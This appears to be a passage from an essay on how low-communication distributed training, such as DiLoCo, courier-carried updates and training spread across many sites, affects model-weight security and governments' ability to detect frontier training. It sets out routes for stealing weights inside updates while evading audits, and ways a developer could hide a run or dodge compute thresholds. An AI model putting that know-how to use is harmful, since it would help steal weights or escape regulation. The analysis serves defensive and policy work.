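Low-communication methods reduce the risk from a link between two sites, but they also make it practical to train at many more sites, each with its own copy of the weights. The net effect on security depends on how the developer uses the saved bandwidth. If the sites synchronize rarely enough, they may not need a link at all, because couriers could carry the updates on drives.

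### The same sites with less traffic

If the developer of the trillion-weight model keeps its two sites but replaces data parallelism with DiLoCo, the link between them carries 17 gigabits per second. Four 100-gigabit encryptors can protect that link, whereas data parallelism needs at least 64. The developer can then afford the most strictly certified devices, with spares.

DiLoCo also lets operators cut the link between sites with less disruption, because both sites can keep training while someone investigates an alarm. Under data parallelism, every false alarm stops the run, which gives operators a reason to ignore doubtful alarms.

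The developer could keep the link disconnected by default. Thiergart and colleagues quote NIST guidance on preventing data theft that includes "disconnecting external network interfaces except when explicitly needed". With $H = 500$ and 4-bit values, each site sends 0.5 TB every 83 minutes, which takes 40 seconds through a 100-gigabit encryptor. A switch could disconnect the fiber for the other 99% of the time, making it hard for an intruder to keep a connection open and explore the other site. This works only if the sites exchange the whole model at once. Streaming DiLoCo and Decoupled DiLoCo send fragments in turn, which keeps the link in use nearly all the time.

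A 4-bit copy of the weights also takes exactly forty seconds to send, so a thief could still send one in place of an update. Long intervals leave more time to check for this. The audit system can replay training steps during the interval, and if the final checks delay each exchange by five minutes, the run takes only 6% longer.

But random checks are less likely to catch a thief when the whole model fits into one update. The thief then needs to tamper with only one of the 500 steps, adding the stolen data to the site's weights as small, random-looking changes that barely affect how the model works. An audit that replays 10% of the steps has a 10% chance of catching this, compared with 92% when the sites send 24 fragments at 4 bits. Replaying the last steps before every exchange would work better, because later training would partly blur anything the thief added earlier.

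Lower traffic also helps an attacker who taps the fiber and hopes to break the encryption later. Recording 100 days of data-parallel traffic would take about 1.7 million TB of storage for each direction. With $H = 500$ and 4-bit values, it would take about 860 TB, which fits in a single rack of drives.

Even so, DiLoCo probably makes the weights safer at the same two sites. Data parallelism needs a link that is always open and fast enough to carry the whole model out in ten seconds, which is a more serious weakness than any of DiLoCo's drawbacks.

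### One drive a day

The SL5 draft allows encrypted physical media in place of a network link between weight enclaves. If each step takes 10 seconds, exchanging updates once a day means 8,640 local steps between exchanges. Each site would send 0.5 TB per exchange at 4 bits per value, or 2 TB at 16 bits. Either update fits on one drive, and the smaller one takes about eight minutes to write at one gigabyte per second.

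The journey takes much longer. Couriers can leave both sites at the same time, but neither site can merge the updates until the other's drive arrives. Suppose that writing, checking and reading the drives takes an hour in total. If the sites are 83 km apart and the journey by road takes an hour, the chips would wait two hours a day, and the two sites together would do 1.8 times the work of a single site that never stopped. If the sites are 1,000 km apart and the journey takes 11 hours, the chips would wait 12 hours a day, and the two sites would do no more work than the single site. A flight that cut the journey to five hours would raise their output to 1.5 times that of the single site.

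The sites could instead keep training while the drives travel and merge the updates late. On the 1,000 km route, the updates would then be more than 4,000 steps old, while the recommended limit from the Streaming DiLoCo tests is five. *LACCO* (2026) uses a 134-million-weight model to compare ordinary DiLoCo, which waits for each exchange to finish, with several methods that keep training during it. The best of these methods matched DiLoCo at an interval of 15 steps, but its loss was 1.4% higher at 30 steps and 2.9% higher at 75. Couriers therefore suit sites that are a short trip apart by road, which are also the sites a developer could most easily join with guarded fiber.

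Moving updates on drives doesn't restore the egress limit either. A drive that can hold a 4-bit update can hold a 4-bit copy of the model, so if drives are exchanged daily, someone could steal the model in a day. A drive with 2 TB of free space beyond the update can also carry the full 16-bit weights. The developer would need drives barely larger than the update and a separate machine to check their contents before they leave.

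Moving updates by courier changes the kind of attack. Nobody in another country can connect to an enclave through a drive, and a thief who takes one in transit gets a single encrypted update, and the loss is obvious. But couriers travel a predictable route every day, and a state could bribe one or swap the drive. The NIST text in the SL5 draft also lists portable storage among the ways malicious code gets into a system. A drive contains its own small computer, which an attacker could alter before the developer buys the drive. The draft calls for "appropriate physical safeguards" but doesn't specify them. Two couriers per trip, keys that travel separately, and drives that the developer destroys after use would be reasonable minimums.

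### How long can the sites train alone?

The longest interval in the first DiLoCo tests was 2,000 steps, which is less than a quarter of a day's training in the example. Most later tests use much shorter intervals. The table converts three sets of results to the same measure, the rise in perplexity when the interval gets longer.

| Test | Model | Copies | Interval | Rise in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
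| First DiLoCo tests (2023) | 150 million | 8 | 50 to 1,000 steps | 2.9% |
| *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) | 178 million | 8 | 30 to 240 steps | 6.0% |
| *LACCO* | 134 million | 4 | 10 to 75 steps | 5.9% |

The results disagree about how long the interval between exchanges can be before training results get worse. *LACCO* kept the other settings fixed as the interval changed, which may exaggerate the harm. The 178-million-weight tests retuned the settings for each interval and still found a larger rise than the first DiLoCo tests did, over a much smaller range of intervals. *Pseudo-Asynchronous Local SGD* (2025) tested a related method on simple stories and found that results got worse from 128 steps upward. Very short intervals aren't ideal for DiLoCo either, since exchanging every five steps in *LACCO* gave a higher loss than exchanging every ten.

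Douillard and colleagues started from a partly trained model, which may explain why long intervals did less harm in their tests. Training normally takes smaller steps as it goes on, so the copies drift apart more slowly. *AutoLoCo* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a controller that lengthens the interval when the copies still agree well, which cut the number of exchanges by 27% without raising the training loss. The paper also cites an earlier rule that lets the interval grow with the inverse square of the learning rate. By that rule, a run that needs an exchange every 86 steps at its highest learning rate could go 8,600 steps between exchanges once the rate has fallen to a tenth of that. Daily exchanges would therefore be possible only near the end of the run, and the 27% saving suggests that the practical gain is smaller than the rule implies.

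The courier schedule may also be less extreme than it looks when measured in steps. A 100-day run with daily exchanges would have 100 exchanges. The main DiLoCo test had 128, and would have had 64 with 1,000-step intervals. A day between exchanges is therefore within the tested range if the damage depends on the fraction of the run that passes between them, but far outside it if the damage depends on the number of steps. I know of no test that separates the two, though one could be run without a frontier model.

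Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, fitted a formula to published experiments for the share of a run's computation that remains useful:

$$\eta_H = 1 - \alpha \log_{10} H$$

For a model of 250 billion weights, $\alpha$ is about 0.05, and it shrinks as models grow. At $H = 8{,}640$ the formula gives 80%, so two sites would do the work of 1.6, before subtracting any time lost to travel. But the formula also gives 70% for a 100-day run in which the sites merge only once, at the end. Averaging separately trained models with no shared starting phase has produced useless models, so the formula must fail somewhere between merging every few hundred steps and merging once. It may or may not hold for a daily exchange.

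Smaller updates could make the courier unnecessary. According to Rahman, updates for Covenant-72B, the 72-billion-weight model trained over the internet, were compressed 146-fold with negligible loss of quality, using error feedback to make up for the omitted values. That is much more compression than the simple rounding tests would suggest is possible. If the same factor applied to the trillion-weight model, an update would be about 14 GB if the factor is measured against 16-bit values, or 27 GB if against 32-bit values. Sending one such update a day would take 1.3 to 2.5 megabits per second, within five times the one-year cap. With a limit just high enough to allow that, stealing a 4-bit copy would take between 18 and 37 days.

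This is the best case for low-communication methods, because an egress limit starts to work again at that point. But it combines the compression from one experiment with a synchronization interval far longer than most other experiments used, and updates covering a whole day of training may not compress as well.

### Reinforcement learning by courier

Thiergart and colleagues suggest, as a "speculative example", that couriers might work for reinforcement learning in which the sites exchange gradients once a day. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, software scores the attempts, and training makes the better ones more likely. Much of the computation goes into generating attempts, which different machines can do separately. When INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-weight model, was trained with reinforcement learning over the internet, the machines generating attempts used four times as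 much computing power as those doing the training, according to Epoch AI.

The idea could work in two ways. In the version the draft describes, both sites generate attempts and train on them, then exchange gradients or outer gradients. Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, report what they believe is the first demonstration of DiLoCo-style reinforcement learning on language models. They trained four models of 1.5 to 7 billion weights on mathematics problems, with four copies of each. The longest stable intervals between synchronizations were eight steps for three models and four for the other. If a step took five minutes, a day would contain 288 steps.

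That result is less damaging than it looks. In these experiments, the machines generating attempts received new weights only when the copies synchronized, so during a long interval their attempts came from an increasingly outdated model. Two enclaves could each send new weights to their own machines after every step, with no traffic between sites. This would remove what Miahi and Belilovsky blame for the instability. The two copies would still drift apart, and nobody appears to have tested how far.

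In the other version, site A does all the training and site B only generates attempts. A sends B the current weights, and B returns text. *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* (Tian, Xie and Wei, 2026) provides good evidence that the weights can be sent rarely. GRPO, a standard reinforcement learning method for language models, usually sends out new weights every few updates, which meant 1,024 transfers in a run of 4,096 updates. Cutting this to four transfers, 1,024 updates apart, matched or beat the standard method on four of five models.

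Making this work required changing the method. Standard GRPO ignores a token whose probability has changed too much since the model generated it, and with such old attempts it ignored so many tokens that the model stopped improving early. Loosening the rule let the model learn quickly at first, but training later collapsed because it kept lowering the probability of the rest of the text in failed attempts that the current model would hardly ever produce. Dropping those attempts kept training stable.

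At 84 seconds per update, 1,024 updates take a day. A courier would carry 2 TB of weights from A to B each morning. The return traffic is small enough for an ordinary capped exit. Each token takes 2 bytes and its probability takes 4, so the 5.5 GB per day that a one-year cap allows is enough for about 900 million tokens. This traffic is also readable text, which is easier to inspect than a gradient.

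This version looks more promising than the draft's own, but it has drawbacks. Tian and colleagues generate all the attempts for a stage before training on them, so two sites that take turns would each sit idle while the other works. Having both work at the same time would make the attempts another 1,024 updates out of date, which is more than the experiments covered. The experiments also used mathematics problems, and a frontier model learning to carry out long tasks with software tools may tolerate out-of-date attempts less well. The security drawback is that every drive would hold the whole model, whereas a drive of outer gradients holds only changes to it.

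Sending only the weights that changed would reduce the volume of data, since Miahi and Belilovsky found that about 99% of 16-bit weights stay exactly the same from one reinforcement learning step to the next. Earlier work they cite found that 5 to 30% changed over longer stretches of training. For the trillion-weight model, those changed weights would take up 100 to 600 GB, plus the space needed to record their positions. The smaller size hardly matters if a courier carries the data on a drive, but a thief who stole the drive would need an earlier copy of the model to use it.

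### More sites, more copies

A developer who no longer needs terabits per second has many more data centers to choose from. Google's 12-billion-weight run across the US, for example, needed only a few gigabits per second. Every site in such a run normally holds the complete model. If each has a 1% chance per year of losing it to a thief, and the chances are independent, the risk for $n$ sites is

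$$1 - (1 - 0.01)^n$$

That comes to 2% for two sites, 8% for eight and 63% for a hundred. The real figures could be higher, because the extra sites would often be smaller, older or rented, and the developer would have less control over who works there.

The temporary learners in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* make the weights harder to protect. A data center that joins for one night receives a full copy of the weights, so it needs the same protection as one that trains for the whole run, and someone has to make sure it deletes its copy afterwards. Recovering failed sites also adds legitimate transfers of the full model.

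Reducing synchronization traffic can also make theft of the weights harder to notice. A link that carries 1.6 terabits per second has to be planned and paid for as a separate project. With $H = 500$ and 4-bit values, synchronization averages 0.8 gigabits per second, so a developer may be tempted to send it over the same network as backups and software updates. Large transfers to other sites then become normal on that network, and a copy of the weights no longer stands out. A developer can avoid this by keeping a dedicated route for synchronization even when the traffic no longer requires one.

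Training quality falls as the number of copies grows, which is one reason to use fewer sites. Epoch AI calculates from Google's results that going from one copy to eight has the same effect as cutting the training computation by a factor of 1.5, and that 10,000 copies might need six times as much computation as a single cluster. Memory is another constraint, since each site needs at least 8 TB, or a hundred chips with 80 GB each, to train one copy of the trillion-weight model. So a company that is short of power has good reason to use four or eight large sites, but little reason to use hundreds. Even going from two sites to eight, though, roughly quadruples the number of places where a thief could find the weights.

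### Could a training run be hidden?

Governments have a related worry, because many proposals for regulating AI rely on frontier training happening in large data centers, which officials can find. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) distinguishes two ways this could change. In distributed training, one organization coordinates several sites, as in the trillion-weight example. In decentralized training, many volunteers or companies contribute chips and nobody is in charge, so there may be no one a government could order to stop.

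They also describe "compute structuring", in which a developer avoids a legal threshold by splitting a run among several cloud companies, so that each sees only a modest job. The companies might detect this if they shared and compared records of how much data their customers exchange and with whom. The timing of the traffic would be less useful. INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-weight model trained over the internet, synchronized only every 38 minutes, and a developer could delay an exchange by a few steps to make the pattern less regular.

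Rahman, who works at MIRI, simulated the extreme case. A proposed international agreement would require owners to register any cluster more powerful than 16 NVIDIA H100 chips. In the simulation, a developer stays below that limit at every site, connects the sites at 100 megabits per second, and trains for up to two years. The table gives the size of each training run in FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations. The last column shows how much computation a single well-planned cluster would need to train an equally good model.

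| Training compute reached | Sites | Cost of hardware | Equivalent in one cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{24}$ FLOP, the proposed agreement's limit | 2 | $1.6 million | $1.3 \times 10^{24}$ |
| $10^{25}$ FLOP, a threshold in the EU AI Act | 34 | $31 million | $6.4 \times 10^{24}$ |
| $3.8 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, as for Llama 3.1 405B | 625 | $441 million | $1.2 \times 10^{25}$ |
| $10^{26}$ FLOP, a threshold in California's SB 53 | 4,706 | $3.8 billion | $2.1 \times 10^{25}$ |

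Small sites can therefore pass all of these thresholds, but the method becomes very wasteful. In the last row, $3.8 billion of hardware produces a model that a single cluster could match with roughly the compute used to train GPT-4, which came out in 2023. The main reason is that a small site has only enough memory for a small model, and training that model for far too long is a poor substitute for training a larger one. No model in the simulation has more than 310 billion weights, so the trillion-weight model would need larger sites or groups of sites that share a copy.

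The larger figures are also uncertain. Rahman fitted the simulation to experiments with at most 16 billion weights and 16 copies, then extended the results to up to 250 times as many copies. The simulation also assumes that the developer has tens of trillions of tokens of good text and can keep the operation secret for years.

The researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz think the fears are overstated. In *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, they argue that only around a dozen companies own enough computing power for frontier models, however many sites they spread it over, and that governments can follow those companies' chip purchases. According to the article, each site would still be too big to hide, and the fiber between sites would require visible construction.

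The point about fiber is weaker now, because Rahman's simulated sites need less than 40 megabits per second, which is below the average upload speed of a US household. The argument about money and chips still holds, and Rahman largely agrees with it, since buying hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of AI chips leaves evidence. Projects that train over the internet had also used only about a thousandth as much computation as the largest models when Epoch AI reviewed them in December 2025. Their computation was growing 20-fold a year, against fivefold for frontier training, so they would catch up in about five and a half years if both trends continued. Epoch AI doubts that they can gather enough chips to do so this decade.

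*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) takes the longer-term danger more seriously. It treats as the strongest sceptical position an argument by a critic named Mueller that AI computing is "just distributed computing", so governing it would require unrealistic control over all distributed computing. The paper warns that within a decade governments could lose the ability to detect frontier training runs by physical means.

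Monitoring network traffic is unlikely to expose hidden training. Sarbakysh and Moskvin detected a DiLoCo run from its bursts of traffic, but they knew which machines to watch and had installed software on them. An inspector looking at the whole internet has neither advantage. Rahman considers traffic monitoring very weak against both companies and states, because a developer can spread an encrypted update over hours and send it through intermediaries. Capping everyone's bandwidth would hinder hidden training, but no government could impose that on ordinary internet users.

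Rahman recommends keeping track of chips and people instead. A registry could record who owns each chip, and the time future chips take to answer a signal could show roughly where they are. Governments could also require registration for clusters with more than 1,280 GB of fast memory, which would close a loophole for slow older chips with plenty of memory. In the simulation, this rule would force a developer to run about five times as many sites to train a model of the same quality. Short-notice inspections have a precedent in nuclear arms control, where the US and Russia carried out 18 a year between 2011 and 2022. Rewards for whistleblowers should work especially well, because hundreds of sites need a large staff, any of whom could report the operation.

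The same staff could also steal the model. In the simulated run with 625 sites, each site holds a full copy of the weights. None could have the guards and shielded rooms that the SL5 draft requires without attracting the attention the developer is trying to avoid.
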